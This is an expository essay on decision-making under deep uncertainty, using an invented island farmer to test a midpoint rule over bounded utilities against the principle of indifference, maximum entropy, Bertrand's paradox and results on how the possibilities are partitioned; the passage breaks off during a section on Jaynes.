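# The principle of indifference and bounded utilities as a guide to action under deep uncertainty

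## The decision problem and the basic concepts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, especially when the results of its acts are uncertain. The orthodox rule weights the value of each possible result by its probability, so an agent who cannot say how probable the results are cannot apply it. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to the possibilities when the evidence favours none over another. If the agent also assumes a worst and a best possible result, it can calculate an average value for an act about which it knows almost nothing else, and compare that average with the value of not acting.

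Suppose a farmer on a remote island grows a grain that brings in a modest harvest every year. A ship leaves behind a sack of seed from a plant that nobody on the island has ever grown. The farmer has one field and can sow either the new seed or the grain. The farmer knows what the grain is worth, but the new plant might feed the whole village, rot in the ground, or spread and choke everything else on the island. There are no records or botanists to consult.

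### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) follows the statistician Leonard Savage in separating acts, states and outcomes. The acts are what the agent can choose: here, sowing the new seed or keeping the grain. The states are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, such as how the plant takes to the island's soil. Each act leads to some outcome in each state, and the outcomes are what the agent cares about. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If the farmer could list every state, the problem might look like this:

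| | Plant thrives | Plant rots | Plant spreads and chokes other crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow the new seed | 8 | −2 | −9 |
| Keep the grain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

According to the orthodox theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. If the three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sowing has an expected utility of 4 − 0.6 − 1.8 = 1.6, which is higher than the 1 from keeping the grain. If the first state's probability is 0.1 lower and the last state's 0.1 higher, sowing has an expected utility of 3.2 − 0.6 − 2.7 = −0.1, and the farmer should keep the grain. This small change in the probabilities changes which act is best, and the farmer has no evidence that would fix them even to within 0.1.

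### What the numbers on a utility scale mean

Averaging utilities makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with two pairs of prizes, where each prize in a pair has a probability of one half. The first pair has utilities 2 and 4 and the second has utilities 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the numbers record only the order of the prizes from worst to best, 5 can be replaced with 10, since the order stays the same. But the second pair's average then rises to 5, which is higher than the first's. An agent who can only rank outcomes therefore can't use averages to choose between the pairs.

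Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we adjust the chances until the two seem equally good to them. If this happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. We could also put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and then Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

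Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
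- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

People resist the continuity condition when the bad outcome is terrible enough. Many would say that no chance of death, however slight, is worth taking for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would accept the slight risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

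The theorem fixes the scale only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. A negative utility therefore does not show that an outcome is bad in itself, and an act with a positive expected utility may still be a mistake if the alternative has a higher one. Utilities also cannot be compared between people, because a utility of −10 might represent torment for one person and a dull afternoon for another.

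Utility also differs from the quantity of whatever the agent wants, so twice the harvest need not have twice the utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* likewise notes that someone who thinks more total welfare is always better may still give it a utility that grows more and more slowly, and will then be cautious about gambles with welfare. In the orthodox theory, caution belongs in the utilities, and an agent who also marks down an act for being risky counts the same dislike of risk twice.

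The farmer can use the lottery method to build a utility scale despite not knowing the probabilities in the actual decision, because the method's lotteries are hypothetical and their probabilities are stated. The farmer can judge what chance of a full village granary, with ruin as the alternative, would be as good as another year of grain, without any view on what chance the sack of seed offers.

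### Risk, ignorance and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between choices in which the probabilities are given and choices in which they are not. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difference with two urns. You have counted the balls in the first and know that exactly half are black and the rest are white, but you know only that each ball in the second is black or white. A bet on the first urn is a case of risk, because you know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A bet on the second is a case of ignorance, because you know only the possible outcomes.

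Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961, and later experiments confirmed it. No single set of probabilities can explain it, because black and white would both have to be less likely than one half in the second urn. Someone who applies the principle of indifference gives each colour in that urn a probability of one half, and is therefore indifferent between the urns. Defenders of Ellsberg's bettors object that this ignores the difference between a probability based on a known count and one assigned without evidence.

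The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Hill, like most economists, uses "uncertainty" for cases without given probabilities. *‘We simply do not know’* uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where the outcomes are identifiable but have no probabilities, and policy analysts who grade uncertainty by levels call the same situation level 4. This report calls all of these cases "ignorance".

Deep uncertainty is the wider notion, in which the evidence does not settle the probabilities and may not settle which outcomes are possible. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds that decision makers may be unsure which actions are open to them or how to value the results, or may disagree among themselves on any of these points. A table like the farmer's presupposes that someone has thought of every act worth considering and every contingency that matters. In Helgeson's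 view, much of the work is in identifying these acts and contingencies, and decision theory offers little guidance on how to do it.

One of Helgeson's examples also bears on the second row of the table, where every entry is 1. Casey Brown and colleagues studied whether to expand the reservoirs that supply Boston as the climate changes, starting with the option of leaving them as they are. They asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would bring the existing system below 95% reliability, meaning the chance of fully meeting demand in a given year. This divides the future into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough". But "too dry" covers many climates, and the existing reservoirs would do badly in some and only slightly miss the target in others, so doing nothing has no single value in that state. A known value for the status quo is therefore an assumption, and a strong one wherever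 the world will change whatever the agent does. The farmer can make it with some confidence after many similar harvests.

The worst kind of gap is an outcome that has not occurred to the agent. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and they distinguish an agent who has no inkling that anything is missing from one who suspects that the list of outcomes is incomplete. Only the second can take the gap into account in deliberation, at least by asking how good or bad the missing outcomes might be. Bounding utility is attractive here because the farmer can hold that no outcome of planting the seed would be worse than ruin or better than lasting plenty, without having to describe every outcome.

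### The principle of indifference and the proposal

Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, where the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. The history *The Principle of Indifference* finds the idea earlier, in Jacob Bernoulli's remarks of 1713 on drawing balls from an urn, and credits Johannes von Kries with the first explicit statement, in 1886, under the name "principle of insufficient reason". John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, thought that name clumsy and renamed it the "principle of indifference". In his formulation, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, they are equally probable relative to that knowledge. He warned that the rule in this form leads to contradictions, because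 the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

People often apply the principle without saying so. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns utilities of 100 to the cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death, and supposes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. B and C then each have an expected utility of 0, compared with 90 for A, so Jill should prescribe A, although she can be certain that one of the other two would do better. Jackson's story gives no frequency for either drug, so the assumption of equal chances rests on the symmetry of Jill's evidence. Few readers would object to it.

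A participant in an online discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* defended equal weights as a general default with a less symmetrical case. An act will lead to an outcome worth 1,000, 500 or −500, nobody can learn anything about which, and doing nothing is worth 0. Equal weights give the act an average of about 333, and the participant thought one should clearly go ahead. Another replied that a very risk-averse person might hold back, but this has little force if the figures are utilities in the strict sense, which already reflect attitudes to risk. A stronger objection in the same thread was that equal weights suit an agent whose evidence is balanced, which is a very different position from having a lot of conflicting evidence and being unable to weigh it.

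The proposal this report calls the midpoint rule goes one step further and requires no list of outcomes. The agent identifies the lowest and highest utilities the act could bring, L and U, and treats every utility between them as equally likely. The agent then acts if and only if the average, (L + U)/2, is higher than s, the utility of leaving things as they are.

From here on, the farmer no longer claims to know the entries in the first row of the table, only that the utility of sowing the new seed lies between −10 and 10. The status quo, another year of grain, has a utility of 1. Since the zero and the unit are conventional, that 1 has meaning only as a position on the scale, 11 of the 20 units up from the bottom, or 55% of the way. In the terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the farmer finds the grain exactly as good as a lottery with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance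 of the worst. Under the midpoint rule, the new seed has a utility of 0, the average of the bounds. This is less than 1, so the farmer keeps growing grain.

### Three kinds of paralysis

Calling the farmer paralysed could mean three different things, and a single choice between the two urns can illustrate all three. Suppose a bet yields 1 unit of utility if the ball is black and nothing otherwise, so that the bet on the counted urn has an expected utility of 0.5.

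If an agent assigns a probability of one half to drawing black from the uncounted urn, the bets are equally good, and the agent may choose between them by tossing a coin.

An agent's belief about the uncounted urn may be too indefinite for one number. Hill represents such a belief by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, in which the probability of black runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent prefers one bet to another only when every distribution in the set favours it, then the agent does not rank the two bets, even as equally good. This differs from a tie because adding a bonus of 0.01 to one of the bets would break a tie, but here it leaves the bets unranked, since 0.51 still falls between 0.3 and 0.7.

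A third agent has the same credal set but judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. That is 0.3 for the uncounted urn and 0.5 for the counted one, so the agent chooses the counted urn. When the familiar option is to do nothing, a rule of this sort can lead an agent to choose inaction repeatedly. The agent may then look unable to decide, although it has a definite ranking with inaction first.

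The lack of a ranking is not by itself a reason to do nothing. Some philosophers conclude that in such a case it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do, and others that the agent may choose either option. Some economists would deny that a ranking can be missing, because they take preferences to be just patterns of choice. The farmer will plant something or leave the field empty, and on these economists' view either choice reveals a preference. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can lack that judgement and still have to choose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it is far from obvious that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

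These distinctions matter for the charge of cluelessness, the claim that the remote consequences of our acts leave us unable to say which act is better in expectation. Cluelessness requires a missing ranking, but the midpoint rule always gives one, since the average of L and U must be higher than, lower than or equal to s. If the grain were worth 0, the two would be equal, and the farmer would keep the grain because the rule requires the average to be higher than s. With the grain at 1, there is no tie. Anyone who thinks the farmer too timid has to dispute the bounds, the even spread of belief between them, or the value of the grain.

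## How the rule turns two bounds into a decision

The midpoint rule uses three numbers, L, U and s. Suppose the farmer allows only five possible utilities for sowing the new seed: −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. If each has a probability of one fifth, the expected utility is (−10 − 5 + 0 + 5 + 10)/5 = 0. The 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 also average 0, because every value below the middle is matched by one equally far above it.

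If any number in the range is possible, we need a density, which is a curve whose area over any stretch of the range is the probability that the utility falls there. An even spread from L to U is a flat line of height 1/(U − L), which makes the total area 1. The expected utility is then

EU(act) = ∫ u/(U − L) du = (U² − L²)/(2(U − L)) = (L + U)/2,

where the integral runs from L to U. The agent acts if and only if this is higher than s. Subtracting L from both sides and dividing by the width of the range gives the same condition in another form:

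(s − L)/(U − L) < 1/2.

The fraction on the left is how far up the range the status quo lies, so the agent acts when the status quo is in the lower half. Equivalently, the agent acts when U − s > s − L, meaning that the most it could gain by acting is larger than the most it could lose. The farmer could gain at most 9 units by sowing the seed and could lose up to 11, so the farmer keeps the grain. The farmer's figures are invented for illustration.

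### Why only the average matters

The even spread affects the decision only through its average. A farmer would also arrive at 0 if she were sure that the seed would bring either ruin or lasting plenty, with equal chances, or if she thought the result would almost certainly be close to 0. Any belief symmetrical about the middle of the range gives the midpoint. The rule therefore amounts to comparing the status quo with a fair coin toss between the best and the worst outcome. The farmer puts the grain 55% of the way up the scale, so for her the coin toss is worse.

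Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, analyse a clinician's choice between aggressive treatment and surveillance, which has the same structure. In their simplest case, treatment neutralises the disease, so its value is the same whether or not the patient is ill. Surveillance has a value of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill, so its expected value is 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness. Because 1 − p is linear in p, a clinician who is unsure of p needs only the average of its possible values.

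As an invented example, suppose treatment is worth 0.7 and p lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The midpoint is 0.25, so surveillance is worth 0.75 and the clinician waits. If the upper bound were 0.6 instead, the midpoint would be 0.35, surveillance would be worth 0.65, and the clinician would treat.

Manski obtains the bounds from evidence in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). A planner knows people's welfare under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and holds a compulsory vote on an alternative. Everyone votes for the policy that is better for them. Under the alternative, those who vote for it would therefore have welfare between their present level and 1, and those who vote against it would have welfare between 0 and their present level.

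Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.6 and 55% vote for the change. The new policy's average welfare must then be at least 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and at most 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. The midpoint is 0.575, which is below 0.6, so a planner who expects the midpoint keeps the current policy despite the majority against it. Manski proves that such a planner adopts the change exactly when its share of the vote exceeds the present level of welfare, so here it needs more than 60%. The proof assumes that the planner expects the midpoint and doesn't show that a planner should.

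### Two arguments for the midpoint

In *Decision Making under Interval (and More General) Uncertainty*, Kreinovich argues for the rule without assuming an even spread of belief. Suppose a method turns any range of utilities into a single utility. The zero and unit of a utility scale are set by convention, so the method should give the same answer whatever scale we use. Every range is a rescaled version of the range from 0 to 1, so if the method values that range at some number α, it must value every other range at the point a fraction α of the way up.

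To fix α, we can consider an event about which the agent knows nothing. One lottery pays the best outcome if the event happens and the worst if it doesn't, and another lottery pays the reverse. The agent knows only that the utility of each lottery lies between 0 and 1, so each is worth α. Suppose a fair coin decides which lottery the agent gets. A mixture of two lotteries that are each worth α should also be worth α. But the coin makes the chance of the best outcome one half, however likely the event is, so the mixture is worth 1/2 and α must be 1/2.

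The weak step is the claim about mixtures, which follows from the independence condition. Ellsberg's bettors would reject that claim. They might value a bet on black and a bet on white from the uncounted urn at 0.3 each, but value a coin toss between the two bets at 0.5, because the toss gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Anyone who finds these preferences reasonable can accept the first half of Kreinovich's argument and still choose an α below 1/2.

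Another argument starts from an agent who distrusts every individual probability distribution and therefore averages over all of them. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) proves that the result is the uniform distribution, provided the averaging treats intervals of equal length alike. If one interval got more probability than another of the same length, the averaging would have favoured it. The proof is correct, but its condition already assumes the indifference between equal lengths of utility that a critic of the midpoint rule would question.

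### What happens when a bound moves

Moving either bound by one unit moves the average by half a unit. Suppose the farmer learns that the plant cannot spread beyond the field, and raises L from −10 to −6. The average rises to 2, above the grain's 1, so the farmer sows the seed. The decision changes at L = 2s − U, which is −8 here. At −8 the two options tie, and the farmer keeps the grain. If L stays at −10, the farmer sows only if U is above 12.

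| L | U | s | Average of L and U | Position of s in the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 55% | Keep the grain |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50% | Tie, so keep the grain |
| −6 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 44% | Sow the new seed |
| −10 | 13 | 1 | 1.5 | 48% | Sow the new seed |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55% | Keep the grain |

The last row describes the same problem as the first, with every utility multiplied by five and then increased by 50. In general, replacing each utility u with au + b, where a is greater than 0, changes the average to a(L + U)/2 + b and the status quo to as + b, so whichever was higher stays higher. We can always set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, as *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) does for bounded consequences in general. On that scale, the grain is at 0.55, and the rule is to act if the status quo is below 0.5.

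Changing a bound is different from this harmless relabelling, though the two are easy to confuse. If the farmer changes the number for ruin from −10 to −6 and leaves the other numbers alone, ruin is now less bad compared with everything else. That is a claim about the world or about the farmer's values, and it needs a reason.

Wide ranges make the verdict fragile. If the bounds were −1,000 and 1,000, with the grain still at 1, the farmer would keep the grain, but raising L by a little over 2 units would reverse the verdict. The farmer would have to know how bad the worst outcome is to within about 0.2%. Few people could judge any outcome that finely, let alone one they have never seen. (If a bound is infinite, there is no midpoint at all.)

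Choosing bounds so wide that nothing could fall outside them, as a cautious agent might, also affects the decision. Dominitz and Manski note that medical statisticians usually let the probability of illness range from 0 to 1. A clinician who applied the midpoint rule to that range would value surveillance at 0.5 for every disease, rare or common, and would treat every patient for whom treatment is worth more than 0.5. Dominitz and Manski observe informally that clinicians rarely regard all values of the probability as equally possible.

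### Choosing between two unknown acts

Now suppose the grain has failed and the ship left two sacks, one of red seed and one of white. The farmer knows only that sowing either one will have a result between −10 and 10. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0, so the two seeds tie under the rule, and the farmer may toss a coin.

Suppose also that the white seed came in a sack of good cloth, worth 0.5. Whether this breaks the tie depends on what the bounds cover. If −10 and 10 are the bounds on everything that could result, including the cloth, both options still average 0. If they are the bounds only on what the plants might do, the total for the white seed runs from −9.5 to 10.5 and averages 0.5, so the farmer should sow it. The second treatment is better here because the farmer gets the cloth whatever the plants do.

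In general, we can divide the value of each option into a known part k and an unknown part r. The difference between the options is

EU(white) − EU(red) = (k_white − k_red) + (E[r_white] − E[r_red]),

where E stands for the expected value. The known difference settles the matter by itself only if the two unknown parts have equal expected values. That is plausible with the cloth, which has nothing to do with how the plant behaves. But suppose the advantage of the white seed is that it grows faster and will feed the village sooner. A plant that grows fast may also be more likely to spread, so the known benefit is itself evidence about the unknown part, and the farmer can no longer assume that the unknown parts cancel out.

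In *Cluelessness*, Greaves defends this kind of cancelling against the philosopher James Lenman's charge of cluelessness, but only in what she calls "simple" cases. The cloth is a simple case, but the fast-growing plant is harder to treat as one.

Dominitz and Manski are more cautious because they don't average over what is unforeseen. They add a "residual state", which stands for everything the decision maker has failed to list, and give it a weight. They then bound how much better or worse one option could be than the other in that state. A known advantage settles the choice only if it is larger than that state's weight times the greatest disadvantage possible in it.

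In the residual state, sowing one seed could turn out up to 20 units better or worse than sowing the other. If that state has a weight of 0.1, the unforeseen could make a difference of up to 2 units either way, which is more than the 0.5 units for the cloth, so the seeds can't be ranked. The cloth would decide the choice only if the weight were below 0.025. Under the midpoint rule, the unforeseen difference averages 0, so the farmer sows the white seed whatever the weight is.

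The bounds on the unforeseen difference need not be symmetrical around zero, however. Dominitz and Manski discuss an argument by the economists Grant and Quiggin that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make unfamiliar options look better than they are. Suppose that unforeseen effects could lower the value of an unfamiliar option by up to 17 units or raise it by up to 3. The midpoint is −7, which a weight of 0.1 reduces to −0.7, enough to outweigh a known advantage of 0.5. An agent who believes that most surprises are unpleasant can therefore follow the midpoint rule and still favour the familiar option.

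When two unknown acts have different ranges, the rule selects the one with the higher midpoint and ignores the widths, so an act with a range from −10 to 11 beats one with a range from −4 to 4, by 0.5 to 0. *On rho in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory* uses the Greek letter ρ for the position of an act's utility within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If one act has both the higher lower bound and the higher upper bound, it has the higher utility whenever ρ is the same for both acts. The choice depends on ρ only if one range lies inside the other. The farmer's original choice does depend on ρ, because the grain's known value of 1 is a range of zero width inside the range for the new seed. If all values of ρ are equally likely, their average is 1/2, which again gives the midpoint.

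Two options can have the same range of utilities even when one is clearly better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with three states. One option yields utilities of 2, 1 and 1, and another yields 2, 2 and 1. The second option is never worse, and it is better in the middle state. But both have the same possible outcomes, 1 and 2, so a rule that treats the outcomes as equally likely gives each an average of 1.5. The midpoint rule also ranks them equally, since it uses only the highest and lowest values. An agent should therefore first check whether one act does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. Treating the three states as equally likely would correctly rank the second option higher, with an average of 5/3 against 4/3, but the results would then depend on how one divides up the states.

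### Adding what the agent does know

Suppose a trader has detailed records from other islands, and the farmer concludes from them that the new seed has an expected utility of 2. The farmer then uses 2 instead of the midpoint and sows the seed, even if the worst outcome is still −10. The bounds imply only that the expected utility lies somewhere between them. The farmer assumed an even spread because they lacked information about the average, which they now have.

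An agent's information is often less convenient than this. The principle of maximum entropy is a method for turning various kinds of information into probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

With two outcomes and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if each outcome has probability one half, 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 if one outcome is certain. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what the agent knows. In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) recommends this distribution as the one that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity.

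Udwadia (1989), in *Some Results on Maximum Entropy Distributions*, derives maximum-entropy distributions for a quantity that lies between two finite values. If the agent knows nothing else, the distribution with the highest entropy is uniform, so the midpoint rule is a special case of the method. If the agent also knows the mean, the density is an exponential curve that rises towards one end of the range, unless the mean is the midpoint, in which case the density is flat.

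On a scale from −1 to 1, the curve is proportional to e^(λx), where λ satisfies coth λ − 1/λ = mean. The farmer's mean of 2 on the range from −10 to 10 becomes 0.2 on this scale, so λ is about 0.615. The density is then about 3.4 times as high at the best outcome as at the worst, and the chance of a result within 2 units of ruin is about 5%, compared with 10% under the even spread. The curve's shape doesn't affect the comparison with the grain, because the farmer already had the mean, but it would matter to someone who refuses any serious chance of falling below some minimum.

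Maximum entropy can change the verdict when the information is about something other than the average utility. Suppose the farmer learns only that there is a 70% chance that the new seed will do better than an empty field, which the farmer assigns a utility of 0. Entropy is highest if the 70% is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the remaining 30% evenly from −10 to 0. The expected utility is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, so the farmer sows the seed, as they would for any chance above 60%.

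Jaynes restricts the method to "testable" information, meaning information that a proposed distribution can be checked against. A 70% chance is testable, but a report that the ship's captain looked pleased with the plant is not, although a sensible farmer would take some notice of it. Jaynes accepts that such reports are information but offers no way to include them. The method can therefore spread probability evenly for an agent whose evidence leans one way.

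*The Widget Problem* shows how much learning a few averages can change a decision. A factory makes 200 widgets a day, all in one colour, and the manager must choose the colour before the day's orders arrive. There are 100 red, 150 green and 50 blue widgets in stock. Knowing nothing about the orders, the manager treats the colours as equally likely to be wanted and makes blue, which would run out first. The manager then learns that average daily demand is 50 red, 100 green and 10 blue, and maximum entropy now favours green. Finally, the manager learns that the average number of separate orders per day is 2/3 for red, 10 for green and 1/2 for blue. The decision changes to red because red orders, though rare, average 75 widgets each, so two on the same day would exhaust the stock.

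A maximum-entropy average can guide a choice and still be a poor prediction. Jaynes expects reliable predictions only where the distribution has a sharp peak, and an even spread has none. For the new seed the standard deviation is about 5.8 units, so the farmer can predict very little about the harvest from the midpoint of 0. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises publishing exact predictions when the data and credible assumptions support only a range, and calls this "incredible certitude". A farmer who told the village that the seed was worth 0 would be making the same mistake. It would be more honest to give the bounds and explain that the decision used their midpoint.

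The answer can also depend on how much detail the agent puts into the calculation, as Kreinovich points out. Suppose a seed has an unknown chance of sprouting, between 0 and 1, and will be worth between 0 and 10 if it sprouts and 0 otherwise. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an expected value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. But an agent who considers only the range of the expected value itself, which is 0 to 10, takes its midpoint and gets 5. If the status quo is worth 3, an agent using the first calculation would keep it, and one using the second would sow the seed. Maximum entropy doesn't remove the difficulty. Jaynes notes that for continuous quantities its results change when one measures the same thing differently, for instance by a square field's area instead of its side length, so the agent must first decide which quantity to spread belief over evenly.

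## Which possibilities should count as equally likely

An agent has to decide what the possibilities are before it can treat them as equally likely. It does this by choosing a partition, which divides what might happen into possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. An agent can partition the states of the world, the physical outcomes of an act or the utilities of those outcomes. Assigning equal probabilities over one of these usually makes the probabilities over another unequal.

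Suppose the harvest from the new seed depends on the wind while the plant is flowering. A north wind would leave the field empty, a south or east wind would bring 81 sacks, and a west wind would bring 100. Suppose also that the utility of a harvest is the square root of the number of sacks, so each further sack matters a little less to the farmer than the one before. The farmer has no idea which wind to expect.

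| What the farmer treats as equally likely | Utilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The four winds | 0, 9, 9, 10 | 7 |
| The three possible harvests | 0, 9, 10 | 6.33 |
| Every utility from the worst to the best | 0 to 10 | 5 |

If the grain is worth 6 on this scale, the farmer should sow the seed according to the first two rows and keep the grain according to the last row, the midpoint rule. Most people would average over the winds, because the winds determine the harvest and the farmer's evidence about them is balanced. An agent who knows less about what produces the outcome has no obvious set of possibilities to average over.

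### Cubes and chords

The best-known illustration comes from *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry and probability by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How likely is a cube to have an edge of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity | Possible range | Range that counts as a yes | Probability under an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
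| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All the rows give the probability of the same event, since a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm exactly when its volume is at most 1 cm³. The probabilities differ because edges between 1 and 2 cm take up half the range of lengths but seven eighths of the range of volumes. Anyone who spreads belief evenly over length therefore puts half the probability on the smallest eighth of the range of volumes.

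The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published puzzles of this kind in 1889. In the most famous one, someone draws a random chord in a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if we spread belief evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if we spread it over the points where the chord meets the circumference, and 1/4 if we spread it over the position of the chord's midpoint within the circle.

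Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, and many later writers agreed. They say we must first find out how someone chose the chord, or how the factory sets its machines. Van Fraassen thinks this response amounts to giving up the principle, which was meant to supply probabilities when a problem leaves them out. If someone has to tell us which quantity to spread belief over, we no longer need the principle.

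### The same problem with utilities

Now suppose the farmer knows nothing about the wind, only that the harvest w will be somewhere between 0 and 100 sacks. Its utility is still √w, so the utility lies between 0 and 10. An even spread over utility gives an average of 5, but an even spread over harvests gives

EU(sow) = ∫ √w/100 dw = 6.67,

where the integral runs from 0 to 100. With the grain at 6, which is as good as 36 sacks for certain, the farmer keeps the grain on the first calculation and sows the seed on the second. The two calculations also imply different chances of beating the grain. An even spread over utility makes a harvest of more than 36 sacks 40% likely, and an even spread over harvests makes it 64% likely.

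An agent for whom each extra sack matters less than the last will be more cautious under the midpoint rule than under indifference about sacks. This is because the agent's utility curve lies above the straight line joining its ends, so an even spread over the number of sacks gives an average utility above the midpoint. The reverse holds if each extra sack matters more, and the two methods always agree only if every sack matters equally.

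### Splitting a state in two

The problem also arises when there are only a few distinct states. Gustafsson illustrates this by applying what he calls the Laplace rule to a choice between two options. The rule assigns equal probabilities to the states and selects the option with the highest expected utility.

| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Average over two states | Average after splitting state 2 |
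|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 5 | (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 4 | (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5 |

In the last column, the agent has divided state 2 into two states, perhaps according to whether it will rain on a distant island. Each option has the same result in both new states. Nothing that matters to the choice has changed, but state 2 now counts twice, so the second option ranks higher.

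The game theorist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to the Laplace rule. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor studied which axioms are satisfied by different rules for choosing without probabilities. The Laplace rule breaks one of his axioms, "column duplication", which requires that adding a copy of an existing column never changes the ranking of the options.

The midpoint rule satisfies this condition, because duplicating a state changes neither the best nor the worst utility. In the example, the midpoints are 5 and 4 both before and after the split. But this immunity has a drawback, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows with a simplified proof of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Suppose that an agent's ranking is transitive, that relabeling states or merging duplicates does not change it, and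 that an option at least as good as another in every state never ranks below it. Then any two options with the same best and worst utilities must rank equally, even if their other utilities differ.

We can write an option as a list of its utilities in three states, such as (0, 10, 10) or (10, 0, 0). Each of these options has the same utility in the second state as in the third, so we can merge those states to get (0, 10) and (10, 0). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so they rank equally. Relabelling also turns (10, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 10), so (0, 0, 10) ranks equally with (0, 10, 10). Any option between them, such as (0, 7, 10), must then rank equally with both.

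But (0, 10, 10) is clearly better than (0, 0, 10), so every rule that meets these conditions shares the midpoint rule's failure to tell such options apart. Gustafsson turns this problem into an impossibility theorem. No rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- Duplicating a state never changes the ranking.
- Two options that differ only by swapping the results of two states rank equally, if neither state is more probable than the other.
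- The ranking is transitive.
- Adding a third option does not change the ranking of the first two.
- An option that is better in some state and worse in none ranks higher.

Gustafsson concludes that Binmore's objection "proves too much", because any rule that keeps the other four conditions must be sensitive to duplicates. This is a good reply to someone who prefers a rival to the Laplace rule, but, as Gustafsson acknowledges, it doesn't help in choosing a partition. He considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. But possible acts include any bet one could make, such as a bet on rain on the distant island. Almost every split would then produce distinct states, and the number of states would become enormous.

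### Indifference between problems

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by applying it to whole problems instead of events. If we have the same knowledge in two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. We do this without noticing when we calculate the odds at poker. Nobody tells us the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the odds should be the same for every initial order. Every hand is therefore equally likely.

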